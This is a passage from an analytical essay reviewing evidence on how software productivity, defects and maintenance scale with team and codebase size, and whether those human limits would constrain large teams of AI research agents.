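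For two of the eight measures, a fitted curve suggested that teams of 7 or 19 people were most productive. The bend disappeared with the controls added, and Gote and colleagues warn against taking the exact numbers seriously. They suspect that studies dominated by small projects found rising returns because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses the trend inside each group. Among projects whose developers each work with the same number of colleagues, output per person falls as teams grow. It can seem to rise in the pooled data because, when a small team grows, each developer also has more colleagues to work with.

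They go too far in calling the rising slope wrong. If people in a group of six get more done because they have more colleagues to work with, the larger group really is more productive per person.

### Editing other people's code

Brooks thought that programmers work more slowly on code they did not write. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer (2019), in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net*, measured this in six open-source projects with more than 1.2 million commits in total. For each contribution, they divided the number of characters the developer changed by the hours since their previous commit, and checked who had written the code being changed. They controlled for file complexity, the developer's experience in the project and individual differences in speed.

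In all six projects, developers edited more characters per hour when they worked on their own code than when they worked on a colleague's. The difference was 14 percent in FFmpeg, a video tool, more than 25 percent in the Linux kernel and 128 percent in igraph, a library for analyzing networks. The hours include sleep and everything else developers do between commits, so the rates are useful only for comparison. Even the comparison may overstate the slowdown, since people often edit a colleague's code to fix a fault, which can take a lot of thought but few keystrokes.

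Unfamiliar code therefore seems to slow people down, but not by enough to explain the decline in large teams. A Linux developer who went from editing only their own code to editing only other people's would slow down by about 21 percent, and this could happen only once. In the sample of 201 projects, output per person fell by at least 13 percent with every doubling of the team. Growing from 2 people to 1,711 takes almost ten doublings, which compounds to a loss of about three quarters. Most of that loss must come from something else, such as time spent on coordination or a growing share of people who contribute very little.

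### Swapping the methods

By this point both sides attributed their disagreement to the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman tested that explanation in their replication. They rebuilt the two original methods, which differ most obviously in whether they measure team size over 5 days or 295 days, and checked that each reproduced its published results. Then they ran each method on the other group's projects.

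Each method largely reproduced its own conclusion regardless of the projects, so differences between the samples don't explain the disagreement. The 295-day method found sublinear growth in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample. The five-day method found superlinear growth in 55 of the 58 projects in which the original study had found none. Gut and Goldman also learned, from the published data and an email exchange with Maillart, that the 2014 study counted edited files as "commits", so a single commit that touched 40 files counted as 40.

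Part of the explanation is a filter in the five-day method, which Gut and Goldman discovered when they could not reproduce the results without it. The original analysis averaged only the 250-day periods in which the fitted exponent differed from zero with a p-value below 0.01. (The p-value is the chance of getting an exponent at least that far from zero if team size had no effect.) With about 50 scattered points in each period, an exponent of 1.5 will usually pass this test and an exponent of 0.3 will often fail it, so the filter biased the average upward. Removing it lowered the average exponents by about 15 percent and raised the number of sublinear projects from 4 to 30, out of 206 in the two samples together. A 15 percent cut would lower 4/3 to about 1.14.

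The 295-day method had the opposite problem, because developers often write code in private and upload it when they open a public repository. The record then shows a burst of output from one or two people in the first days, which makes small teams look extremely productive. Scholtes and colleagues mention such uploads in a footnote. When Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days of each project, the number of superlinear projects rose from 29 of 217 to 76 of 207.

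Dropping 330 days is a crude fix, since a small team really can write quickly in those months, when there is little existing code to break. But the problem may also affect the study of 201 projects, which discarded the largest and smallest 2.5 percent of commits. Gut and Goldman found that the same trimming did not remove the distortion from the 295-day method, possibly because people upload old code one module at a time. The exponents of 0.49 to 0.80 may therefore be somewhat too low.

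To see how much these corrections achieve, one can compare the share of projects that each method classes as superlinear.

| Comparison | Gap between the two methods |
|---|---|
| Original methods, each on its own projects | 99 percentage points |
| Original methods, both on all projects | 85 points |
| Corrected methods, each on its own projects | 71 points |
| Corrected methods, both on all projects | 49 points |

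Correcting the methods closes more of the gap than pooling the projects does, but about half of it remains.

The time windows are a likely cause of the rest of the disagreement. Gut and Goldman left the window lengths unchanged and list them as a question for future work. The five-day method compares busy weeks with quiet weeks, while the 295-day method compares periods when the project had many recent contributors with periods when it had few. Both results can be true of the same project, because each person may do more in a busy week but less over the years as the number of contributors grows. The 295-day comparison is closer to what a manager wants to know before enlarging a team, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of team size from that of project age, since projects get older as they get bigger.

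### From commits and volunteers to firms

Counting commits makes large teams look more productive than other measures do, but the effect is too small to explain the dispute. In the data of Scholtes and colleagues, the team exponent is 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for characters. In the 201 projects, it is 0.80 for commits and between 0.66 and 0.71 for six of the other seven measures. Both differences are about 0.1, which fits the idea that people in large teams make smaller commits. The gap between 0.14 and 4/3 is more than ten times as large.

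All eight measures track how much code changed, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. None of them reflects whether a change was worth making. Maillart and Sornette point out that an edit of a few characters may close a security hole. Gut and Goldman raise commits by bots and AI agents as an open question for this kind of research.

Volunteer projects are an imperfect guide to firms because they may overstate some of the losses from larger teams and understate others. In the 58 projects, absence accounts for more than half of the fall in output per team member, and a firm avoids most of that because its employees are paid to work regularly. But employees may get in each other's way more. A 2019 study by Gote and colleagues compared igraph with one company's commercial product. Over a year, the average igraph developer edited the code of one or two other people, while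 the average developer at the company edited the code of four to eight. For most of the period, most of the company's edits were to code that someone else had written. The comparison covers only one company, though, and Gote and colleagues suspect that its code review process is responsible for the overlap.

Studies of firms also find that output per person falls in larger teams. Scholtes and colleagues cite work by Blackburn and co-authors on projects in Japan, the United States and Western Europe, and by Maxwell and co-authors on 99 European Space Agency projects. So the direction of the effect probably carries over from volunteers to employees. The size of the exponent is much less certain, and forecasters of AI research have a wide range to choose from. For human teams of up to about 1,700 people, 0.66 to 0.80 seems the most defensible choice, because it comes from the best sample and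 does not control for habits that change as a team grows. A million AI researchers would be almost 600 times the size of the largest team in that sample.

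## Code studies: how defects and maintenance grow with a codebase

Repository studies count changes to code, but they don't measure how many of those changes were mistakes or how much later work each one creates. If AI agents write code much faster than people do, defects and maintenance could slow them as much as coordination does.

People often conflate three complaints about large codebases. A program of a million lines almost certainly contains more faults than one of 100,000 lines. It may also have more faults per thousand lines (a higher defect density). And a given change may take more work than it would have when the program was younger and smaller.

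If fault density stays constant at one per thousand lines, a million-line program has 1,000 faults and a 100,000-line program has 100, so an AI company with ten times the labor could keep up. If density rises with size, ten times the labor isn't enough. If each change gets harder as the codebase grows, work slows down even in code without faults.

### Faults in short and long modules

Most defect studies compare the modules of one program, because a program with hundreds of modules provides hundreds of data points. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) examined two releases of an Ericsson telephone switching system, with 140 and 246 modules. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) repeated the analysis on five releases of a later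 Ericsson product. Each release had 71 to 302 modules and 1,523 to 5,369 faults.

In both studies a minority of modules had most of the faults. The worst fifth of the modules had 60 percent of the faults that testers found before release in the original study, and 63 to 80 percent in the five later releases. Those modules made up only 23 to 32 percent of the code, so they were not simply the longest ones.

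Length turned out to be a poor guide to the number of faults. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.06 to 0.37 across the five releases, so length explained at most 14 percent of the variation. Density did not rise with length either. In four of the five releases, modules of more than 20,000 lines had the lowest density of any size group, at 0.5 to 1.1 faults per thousand lines, against 3.4 to 4.8 in modules of under 5,000 lines. (The exception was a release with only three modules that long.)

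The correlations may be too low, because Galinac Grbac and colleagues left out modules with no reported faults. If most of those were short, including them would strengthen the link between length and faults. Fault counts also depend on how hard people look. In the two original releases, modules with no faults after release contained 93 and 77 percent of the faults found before release, perhaps because testers had searched them most thoroughly. In the five later releases, such modules contained only 2 to 26 percent. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* concludes that models based on size and complexity alone cannot predict defects accurately, partly because they ignore how people introduce and detect defects.

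*An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship* (Koru, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) found a clearer effect of size in four large programs, including the Mozilla browser and the Eclipse programming environment. Longer classes (the modules of an object-oriented program) had more defects, but the number of defects grew much more slowly than length. In Mozilla and Eclipse, inspectors who spent 80 percent of their time on 100-line classes and the rest on 1,000-line classes would find more than twice as many defects per hour as inspectors who did the opposite. If inspection time is proportional to length, this implies that a 1,000-line class has less than 2.9 times as many defects as a 100-line class.

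### The supposed ideal module size

Some researchers went further and claimed that modules have an ideal length, with defect density rising in modules that are shorter or longer. They disagreed about the length, even within one language. One study recommended 83 statements for Ada and another 225 lines, while the figure for Jovial was 877 lines. El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000) call this claim the Goldilocks Conjecture in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* and argue that half of the pattern comes from how density is calculated.

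Density is faults divided by size, so a plot of density against size has size on both axes. Suppose every module has two faults, regardless of its length. A 100-line module then has 20 faults per thousand lines and a 1,000-line module has 2. The plot falls steeply, although length has no effect on the number of faults. El-Emam and colleagues give a formula for the correlation that appears when faults and size are unrelated. It can be written as

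r ≈ −v / √(v² + w²)

where v is the standard deviation of size divided by its mean, and w is the same ratio for faults. If the two ratios are equal, r is about −0.71, which looks like strong evidence that short modules are bad.

The critique goes too far when it cites a simulation by Rosenberg as showing that fault density correlates negatively with size whatever the true relation between faults and size. The correlation is zero if faults rise in exact proportion to size, because density is then constant, and positive if they rise faster.

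The short modules in the example really do have more faults per line, but the falling curve does not show why. Malaiya (2000) treats some faults as belonging to the module rather than to its lines, such as mistakes in the parameters that modules pass to each other. If that is right, splitting a program into more modules would add faults of this kind. But merging short modules would not reduce the number of faults if they have more faults per line because they do harder jobs.

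The other half of the conjecture is that faults multiply once a module passes some threshold of length. El-Emam and colleagues tested this on two C++ systems and a commercial Java application, using four measures of size, and found no threshold.

This evidence doesn't settle how defect density changes as a whole program grows. A codebase that goes from 100,000 lines to a million mostly gains modules, and the new modules can interfere with the old ones. Measuring the change requires following a single program over time.

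### Faults in Linux as it grew

In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) ran automatic checkers over the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They covered every 2.6 version from December 2003 onwards, and version 3.0 from July 2011. The checkers look for about a dozen kinds of mistake, such as using memory after freeing it, or taking a lock and never releasing it. The researchers then checked the reports by hand and confirmed 3,146 faults.

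The kernel's code grew by 160 percent in those years while its number of faults grew by 12.5 percent, so fault density fell by 57 percent, to fewer than 90 faults per million lines. Programmers introduced faults at an increasing rate, but the rate at which they removed them increased slightly faster.

Earlier in the kernel's history, faults grew faster than the code. A 2001 study by Chou and co-authors, which Palix and colleagues set out to update, found that the code grew 17-fold and the faults 33-fold between version 1.0 and version 2.4.1, so fault density roughly doubled. Faults grew as code size to the power 1.23 in that period and 0.12 in the later one. The 1.23 figure is shaky because the study's checkers reported only about 1,000 faults in version 2.4.1, which implies about 30 in version 1.0.

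Defect density both rose and fell in the same program, which size alone can't explain. Linux gained many developers between the two periods and changed its release process. Fault-finding tools also came into regular use, though Palix and colleagues think the tools had only a small effect on these kinds of fault. According to USENIX (2018), two kinds of null-pointer mistake kept declining up to version 3.19, but programmers had introduced more than half of the 208 remaining faults of one kind since version 3.0.

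The checkers would miss many of the faults that matter most to the objection from scale, because they look for recognizable patterns, mostly inside one function or along a chain of function calls. For example, changing how one module stores dates can break the billing module even though neither module contains such a pattern.

### Lehman's laws and measured growth

A falling defect density also doesn't show that a program remains easy to change. The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied several large systems and formulated laws of software evolution. According to the summary in Godfrey and Tu's *Evolution in Open Source Software*, adding code becomes harder as a system grows unless its developers deliberately reorganize the design. Another of the laws holds that the effort behind each release stays constant over a system's life.

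If both are true, growth should slow down. Władysław Turski modeled the slowdown as an inverse square:

growth per release = constant / size²

Under this rule, size grows with the cube root of the number of releases. A system that reached a million lines after 10 releases would reach two million after 80.

Godfrey and Tu expected Linux to slow down in this way, especially since volunteers tend to prefer writing new code to restructuring old code. Instead, they found that it was speeding up. They measured 96 versions, up to January 2000, and fitted the equation

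lines = 0.21 × days² + 252 × days + 90,055

which leaves out comments and blank lines and counts days from the release of version 1.0 in March 1994. The fit is extremely close (R² = 0.997). By this equation, the kernel was growing by about 250 lines a day at the start and about 1,150 a day at the end.

That contradicts Turski's curve, but it is weaker evidence about Lehman's main claim. Linux had more than 300 named contributors by 2000, and its growing popularity was bringing in code from companies such as IBM, so the kernel could have grown faster even if each contributor found the work harder. Much of the code was also easy to add, because device drivers made up 59 percent of version 2.4.1 and one driver seldom depends on another. The programming language Perl fared worse. Its maintainers began a massive redesign because they considered the old core nearly unmaintainable. One of them said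 newcomers could hardly change it "without breaking more things than you're adding".

*The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software* (Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten, 2016) found that the median codebase among 2,118 open-source projects grew by 21 percent a year, doubling about every 42 months. Larger projects did not grow at a lower percentage rate than smaller ones. The paper also collects figures for long-lived systems, most of them commercial.

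| System | Period | Millions of lines at start | Millions of lines at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell flight management | 1978–2010 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Oracle Solaris | 2000–2011 | 2.56 | 6.6 | 9% |
| Philips magnetic resonance scanner | 2002–2010 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 13% |
| Linux kernel | 1994–2008 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 32% |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that large programs become unworkable, because Hatton and colleagues kept only projects with continuous and generally increasing growth. That would have excluded any project that had stalled because nobody could safely change it. They also point out that a codebase growing by a constant percentage needs an exponentially growing supply of programmers.

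Growth curves are therefore a weak test of Lehman's claim, and his "unless" makes it hard to refute with any curve. A more direct test would measure how much work similar changes take as a program ages. Godfrey and Tu mention one such approach from Eick and co-authors, who suggested that a program is probably poorly designed if fixing a fault often means editing many files. Linux had no change logs detailed enough to check this.

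### AI agents extending their own code

AI agents make a direct test easier, because researchers can give many agents the same series of changes and see what happens to the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight rounds of new requirements. An agent writes a program for the first round and extends its own code in each later one. It starts every round without memory of the earlier conversations, and it never sees the tests used to grade its code.

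In one problem, an agent builds a code search tool. The first version only needs to search Python files, but later rounds add other languages, more complicated search patterns and automatic fixes. An agent that designs the first version around Python has to rewrite much of it later.

None of the 15 models passed every round of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8 percent of the 196 rounds. This measure is strict because each round repeats the tests from earlier rounds, so a single early mistake can make a model fail every later round. Counting only the tests new to each round, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent.

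The code also deteriorated. Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion, starting with a weight for every function:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every "if" and loop. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Erosion rose over the rounds in 77 percent of runs, mostly because agents kept adding branches to functions that were already complicated. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240.

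Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 Python repositories written mainly by people. Among those repositories, hobby projects had about the same erosion as famous ones, so the difference between amateur and professional code doesn't fully explain the gap. Orlanski and colleagues also report that agents' code eroded about five times as fast per step, but that comparison is less convincing because a step is a whole new feature for an agent and may be a tiny edit in a human repository.

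The average cost of a round rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last. This is the experiment's closest measure of how much harder the program became to change, but it mixes several causes. Later requirements may be more difficult, and an agent has to read more code before it can start. Separating these causes would require giving the same late task to agents working on a clean program of the same length.

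When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion in its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. The share of rounds it passed also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. With these instructions, the code in most cases started out cleaner but then deteriorated about as fast as it did without them, though GPT-5.4's code improved over the rounds.

Lehman's law makes an exception for code that is reorganized, but the experiment leaves that work out. It sets aside no round for cleanup, and nobody reviews the code between rounds, whereas Anthropic, for example, has AI review code changes. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which stronger models have since replaced, and agents have built or ported whole programs far larger than the ones in the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that agents in early 2026 let code decay when nobody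 asked them not to, but much weaker evidence that they can't avoid it.

Other benchmarks, SWE-EVO, SWE-CI and EvoClaw, start from human-written code and take their tasks from the histories of mature open-source projects. EvoClaw makes an agent build on its own earlier changes over 98 milestones, and Orlanski and colleagues report that its pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent. They also cite comparisons of AI-written and human code outside such benchmarks, including a large study by Cotroneo and co-authors (2025). In those comparisons, the AI-written code was more complex per line, and its most common flaws were redundant steps, duplication and unnecessary conditions. Such flaws make code harder to change, but a program with many of them can still work.

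### When upkeep cancels a gain in speed

A team can stop making progress even if defect density and the work per change stay constant, because total maintenance grows with the amount of code. In a simple model from the software consultant James Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, each month a team spends writing code creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in each year after that, for as long as the code exists. Maintenance here means fixing bugs, cleaning up and upgrading the outside software the program relies on, but not adding features.

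With these numbers, a new team spends all its time on features in the first month and about 65 percent of it after a year. The share drops below half after 31 months and is about 12.5 percent after ten years. If the code needs half as much maintenance, the share drops below half after 68 months, and if it needs twice as much, after 10 months.

Shore then gives the team an AI agent in month 36. Suppose the agent doubles the speed of writing code, but each unit of its code takes twice as much work to maintain. Output nearly doubles at once, but returns to its old level after five months. A few months later, it is lower than it would have been without the agent. If the agent's code takes the same work to maintain as human code, the gain lasts 19 months, and around month 86 output falls below what it would have been without the agent. Going back to writing code by hand doesn't help, because the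 extra code still needs maintenance. The team stays ahead only if the work of maintaining each unit of code falls by the same factor as writing speed rises.

Upkeep limits how much code a team of fixed size can own, and writing code faster only makes the team reach that limit sooner. If each month's worth of code takes 5 days a year to maintain, a developer with 250 working days a year can maintain at most 50 months' worth, and then has no time to write anything new.

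Shore's figures of 10 days and 5 days are his guess at what a crowd of developers "might" say, not survey results. He thinks they match his experience with startups that slowed down after five to nine years. He also concedes that real teams did somewhat better than the model, possibly because they left bugs unfixed, hired more people or started over.

For AI research, the most important assumption in Shore's model is that the agent speeds up writing code but not maintaining it. Shore mentions only briefly, at the end, that an agent might do both. If it also halves the time each maintenance job takes, his condition is met and the team keeps its doubled output. An AI company that uses the same agents for both would therefore lose its gain only to the extent that they are worse at maintaining code than at writing it. It could also keep adding agents, which would increase the amount of code it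 can maintain. Much research code is also short-lived, since nobody needs to maintain a script for a failed experiment. Shore's model applies better to the shared code for training and testing AI models, which a company keeps for years.

### How long it takes to find a fault

*Coding Intelligence Asymptotics* (2025), an essay on what happens when programming labor becomes almost unlimited, argues that agents could cope with far larger codebases than people can. A good developer looking for a bug can rule out part of the code immediately, and each test rules out more. If every test eliminates half of the remaining code, the number of tests needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of lines. That is about 17 tests for 100,000 lines, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion.

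Some faults arise only from a combination of lines in different places. There are roughly N^k ways to choose k lines out of N, and the logarithm of N^k is k × log(N), so finding a fault that involves three lines takes at most about three times as many tests as finding a fault in a single line. The essay concludes that codebases will become much larger and that compile time might be the limiting factor.

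This argument uses no data, but its result is close to the cost records. If defect density is constant, a program that grows from 100,000 lines to a million has ten times the faults. Under the logarithm, each fault also takes 20 percent more tests to find, so total search effort rises 12-fold. Total effort rises 12.6-fold in COCOMO II at its nominal settings. A logarithm is therefore compatible with a mild diseconomy of scale and rules out only a severe one.

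The argument also assumes that tests stay quick. If every test has to run the whole program, and a program with ten times as much code takes ten times as long to run, each search takes 12 times as long instead of 1.2 times. In machine learning, some faults show up only as a slightly worse model after days of training, so finding one with 20 tests in a row would take months.

A repair can also introduce a new defect. If hidden dependencies in a huge codebase raised the chance of that to 90 percent, far above Brooks's estimate, fixing a fault and the defects that followed from it would take ten repairs on average, no matter how quickly an agent found each one.

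## Arguments about causes: which human limits apply to AI researchers

The team exponents of 0.66 to 0.80 describe human teams, and whether they also apply to AI researchers depends on why output per person falls as teams grow. Brooks and later writers blame several things, including the time spent training newcomers and talking to colleagues, and the fact that nobody remembers all of the code. Some of these hardly apply to copies of one AI model, while others affect any workers who share a codebase. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in human teams, so arguments about causes can suggest whether AI teams would scale better than human ones, but not what their exponent would be.

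### Training newcomers and remembering the code

In Brooks's example, the late project stays late after the manager adds two people. If the newcomers had needed no training and the work had divided freely, the team of five could have done ten person-months of work in the two months left, enough to finish the remaining nine. Copies of an AI model come close to needing no such training. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context (the text it has available while it works). A company could let one agent study a codebase and then start a thousand copies from that point. Trammell thinks this could greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together productively, but the increase would happen only once.

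A model's context is finite, though. A line of code takes very roughly ten tokens, the word fragments that models process, so a million lines come to about ten million tokens. A model with a context of a million tokens can hold only a tenth of that codebase at once and has to search for the rest, so it may miss a distant module that its change will break. Engineers can't hold a million lines in mind either, but someone who has worked on a program for years remembers which parts are fragile and which repairs have already failed. An agent that starts afresh has only what earlier agents wrote down. A company could train a model on its own code so that every copy carried this knowledge in its weights, but it would have to repeat the training as the code changed.

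McKinney raises a related worry based on Conway's law, the observation that a program's structure tends to resemble the communication structure of the organization that built it. He asks what this implies for agents with no lasting memory or shared understanding of the system. He leaves the question open, but reports that separate agent sessions may produce contradictory plans, which a person then has to reconcile.

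### Talk and divided ownership

Copies of an AI researcher stop being identical as soon as they start different tasks. After a day of separate work, each has seen results that the others haven't, so they still need to communicate.

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged the messages in 1,902 runs by teams of up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one task, the number of messages grew as team size to the power 1.92, almost as fast as the number of pairs in Brooks's argument. Most of the growth came from an early round of introductions. On a longer task, teams of 16 sent no more messages than teams of eight, because they mostly switched from messaging individual agents to broadcasting to everyone.

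Broadcasting does not necessarily escape the pair formula, because agents still have to read the messages. If every agent reads every broadcast, the averages imply about 120 messages received in a team of eight and about 520 in a team of 16, so reading would more than quadruple when the team doubles. Shared files can help, since agents need to open only the ones they want. On a message-heavy task, requiring files cut the text that eight-agent teams produced by about 42 percent, but the rule added cost on a task where agents already passed their work through files. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes organizing agents like Brooks's "surgical team", which limits who interacts with whom.

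Human teams divide ownership of the code partly because no one can master all of it. AI copies can move between parts more easily, but they still have to divide the work to do it in parallel. Destefanis and Aste gave teams of agents an invoice calculation with eight steps. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs. When eight agents owned one step each, all ten runs failed because the agents discussed whether to round at every step or once at the end but never agreed. But the experimenters had shown each agent only its own part of the specification, which a company would have no reason to do. The failure is therefore mostly evidence about the effects of dividing information, a problem that copies can largely avoid.

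Full information doesn't remove the dependencies between parts. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) points out that when parts interact, improving each one separately doesn't necessarily improve the whole. Its solution is to tell each agent how that agent's changes affect the other parts. On a robot-routing task, six agents working this way searched about twice as fast as one, which corresponds to a team exponent of about 0.39.

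Agents can also edit the same code at the same time. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, tried to merge pairs of changes that agents had open simultaneously in one repository. The changes conflicted in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7 percent of pairs from different products. Fifty open changes make 1,225 pairs, so code conflicts can grow as Brooks's formula describes even if the agents don't communicate. The rate per pair should be lower in a large codebase, where changes are more spread out. An agent can often redo a small change that conflicts. Two changes that merge cleanly but break the program together are a worse problem, which Xu and colleagues did not measure.

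### Conflicting interests and review

People on a project compete for credit, budgets and promotion. COCOMO II gives a rough idea of how much effort this adds. In that model, raising "team cohesion" from nominal to perfect would cut the effort for a million-line program by about 20 percent. AI copies with a common goal have no careers to protect, and Trammell adds that they presumably wouldn't leave to found a rival company.

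A common goal doesn't guarantee good teamwork, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that models can fail to collaborate even when they lose nothing by helping. Going from 10 agents to 20 also lowered efficiency for nearly every model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent. According to the paper, the agents may have struggled to keep up with requests, so congestion seems a more likely cause of this drop than conflict.

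Copies of an AI researcher would review its work quickly, but they may have the same blind spots. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents based on 23 models write the same missile-launch decision program. They ran the 48 versions that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but would have cut it to less than one if the failures had been independent.

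Voting is only a stand-in for review, but it suggests that a second AI opinion is useful, though much less useful than the computing it takes might imply. Copies of a single model would probably share even more mistakes than these mixed versions did. Human programmers share mistakes too. In the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues were repeating, 27 programmers worked separately, yet their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

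### Tasks that have to wait

Adding copies of an AI researcher does not speed up a chain of tasks in which each needs the result of the one before. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming subtasks. When 16 of the subtasks depended on each other, extra agents brought almost no speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts. Trammell notes that a training run is also partly a chain of this kind, because some of its computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but finishing one run sooner takes something like faster chips.

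### Copies with the same ideas

Identical copies of a model are easy to coordinate, but they are also likely to pursue the same ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), models repeatedly chose combinations of concepts for new research. Claude included sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of neural networks, in 43 percent of its choices, and Gemini included them in 26 percent. If a thousand copies of Claude chose independently at that rate, about 430 would be working on sparse autoencoders. *ResearchGym* (2026) looked at more than 20 attempts by agents to stop a model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. The methods had different names, but all followed one template. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' research ideas cover a much narrower range than those in human papers and strongly favor joining two existing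 techniques.

It is less clear how deep the problem goes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models mostly gave one of two answers, a river or a weaver, when asked for a metaphor involving time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with newer models and found a river in 80.5 percent of answers, but also many rarer images. They objected that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They also showed that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

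Most of these results also come from sessions that share no information. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked for ten product ideas gives an inventive list, but the ideas repeat when someone makes the same request in a hundred new sessions. A company could have one agent write a long list of research directions and assign each copy a different one. That would prevent much of the duplication, though it can't produce ideas that the model would never list. Variety seems worth some effort, since *FML-bench* (2025) found that, among research agents built on the same model, those that explored more widely tended to get better results.

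Trammell agrees that AI teams are currently much less diverse than human ones and calls this a severe limitation. He expects it to be temporary because neural networks are far easier to reshape than brains, and further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. But agents that think differently may also be harder to coordinate. The higher conflict rate between different agent products may be a sign of this, although those pairs came from different repositories.

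### Lossy self-improvement and the complexity brake

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert cites duplicated work as one reason not to expect runaway progress. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects friction to use up much of the gain each time, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

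Part of the friction is that similar agents draw on the same set of solutions. Another part is that people can supervise only so many agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, and some can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents could manage other agents instead, but Lambert says AI models will soon run into the same limit. He doesn't explain why. He also thinks that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's test error, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. Finally, even if AI copies have no personal ambitions, people would still argue over which projects get the computing power as long as human executives make the decision.

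These arguments rest on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that further progress gets harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. Lambert quotes a passage that supports this idea with evidence that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. But patents are a crude measure of discovery, and the total can rise even as the number per person falls. The complexity brake is also a case of ideas getting harder to find, not a coordination problem, so counting it again as a drawback of large teams would overstate the case against fast progress.

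### Essential complexity

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, gave another reason to doubt that tools could transform programming. He divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential complexity belongs to the problem itself, such as deciding what a program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental complexity comes from the means of expressing the solution, such as awkward languages and slow machines. If a share e of the work is essential, a tool that removes everything else speeds up the work by at most

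1 / e

which is Amdahl's law with essential work in place of sequential work. A tenfold gain would require accidental work to make up at least nine tenths of the total. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which caps the gain at about a factor of two. He also thought that essential complexity grows faster than program size, because a larger program has more parts that differ from each other and interact. In his view, communication problems in teams follow from this.

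Brooks considered AI and dismissed it. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it."

The programmer Dan Luu replied in *Against essential and accidental complexity* that nobody can know how much work is accidental, because people don't attempt problems that their tools make hopeless. His best example is Windows 2000, where about 1,400 developers worked on roughly 30 million lines of code. They had no version control system that could handle separate branches at that scale, so they copied the code and merged it by hand. On a good day, the team could merge 100 changes, or one per developer every 14 working days. Later tools removed that limit. Luu thought the essential part of his own work, which included searching logs and querying performance data, was under one percent.

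Luu's rebuttal refutes Brooks's factor of two, because log searches and merge tools involved more accidental work than Brooks imagined. The rebuttal is weaker on how complexity grows with size, because Luu's personal examples are short tasks, not the design of a large system. The Windows example even shows that a big team's size held it back until better tools raised the limit.

A more basic weakness is that Brooks's argument about the limits of tools applies when people still do the conceptual work, whereas in fully automated research AI would do that work too. One of Brooks's remedies was to find and develop great designers, and if an AI model became a great designer, a company could copy it.

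McKinney thinks agents are still far from that. In his experience, they remove accidental complexity so easily that they create more of it, because they can't reliably tell which complexity a problem requires. He admits that these complaints may seem outdated in two years.

### The novelty bottleneck

Jacky Liang turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. A person directs agents through a task made up of E decisions. A share ν (nu) of the decisions is new to the agents, so the person has to say what he or she wants. The person also checks results, corrects errors and divides up the task, and each of these takes time in proportion to E:

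human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

Better agents shrink the four terms in the brackets, but unless all four reach zero, doubling the size of a task still doubles the human effort it requires. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| The decisions are roughly independent | One high-level instruction can settle many decisions, so people have less to specify |
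| Each decision is either new to the agent or routine | The line between the two blurs, but effort still grows with the task |
| Checking takes work in proportion to output | Automatic tests or proofs could make checking almost free |
| People know what they want and supply the goals | An AI with its own goals needs no instructions, and the model no longer applies |
| Agents don't learn during a task | Time spent on instructions could grow only as the logarithm of task size |

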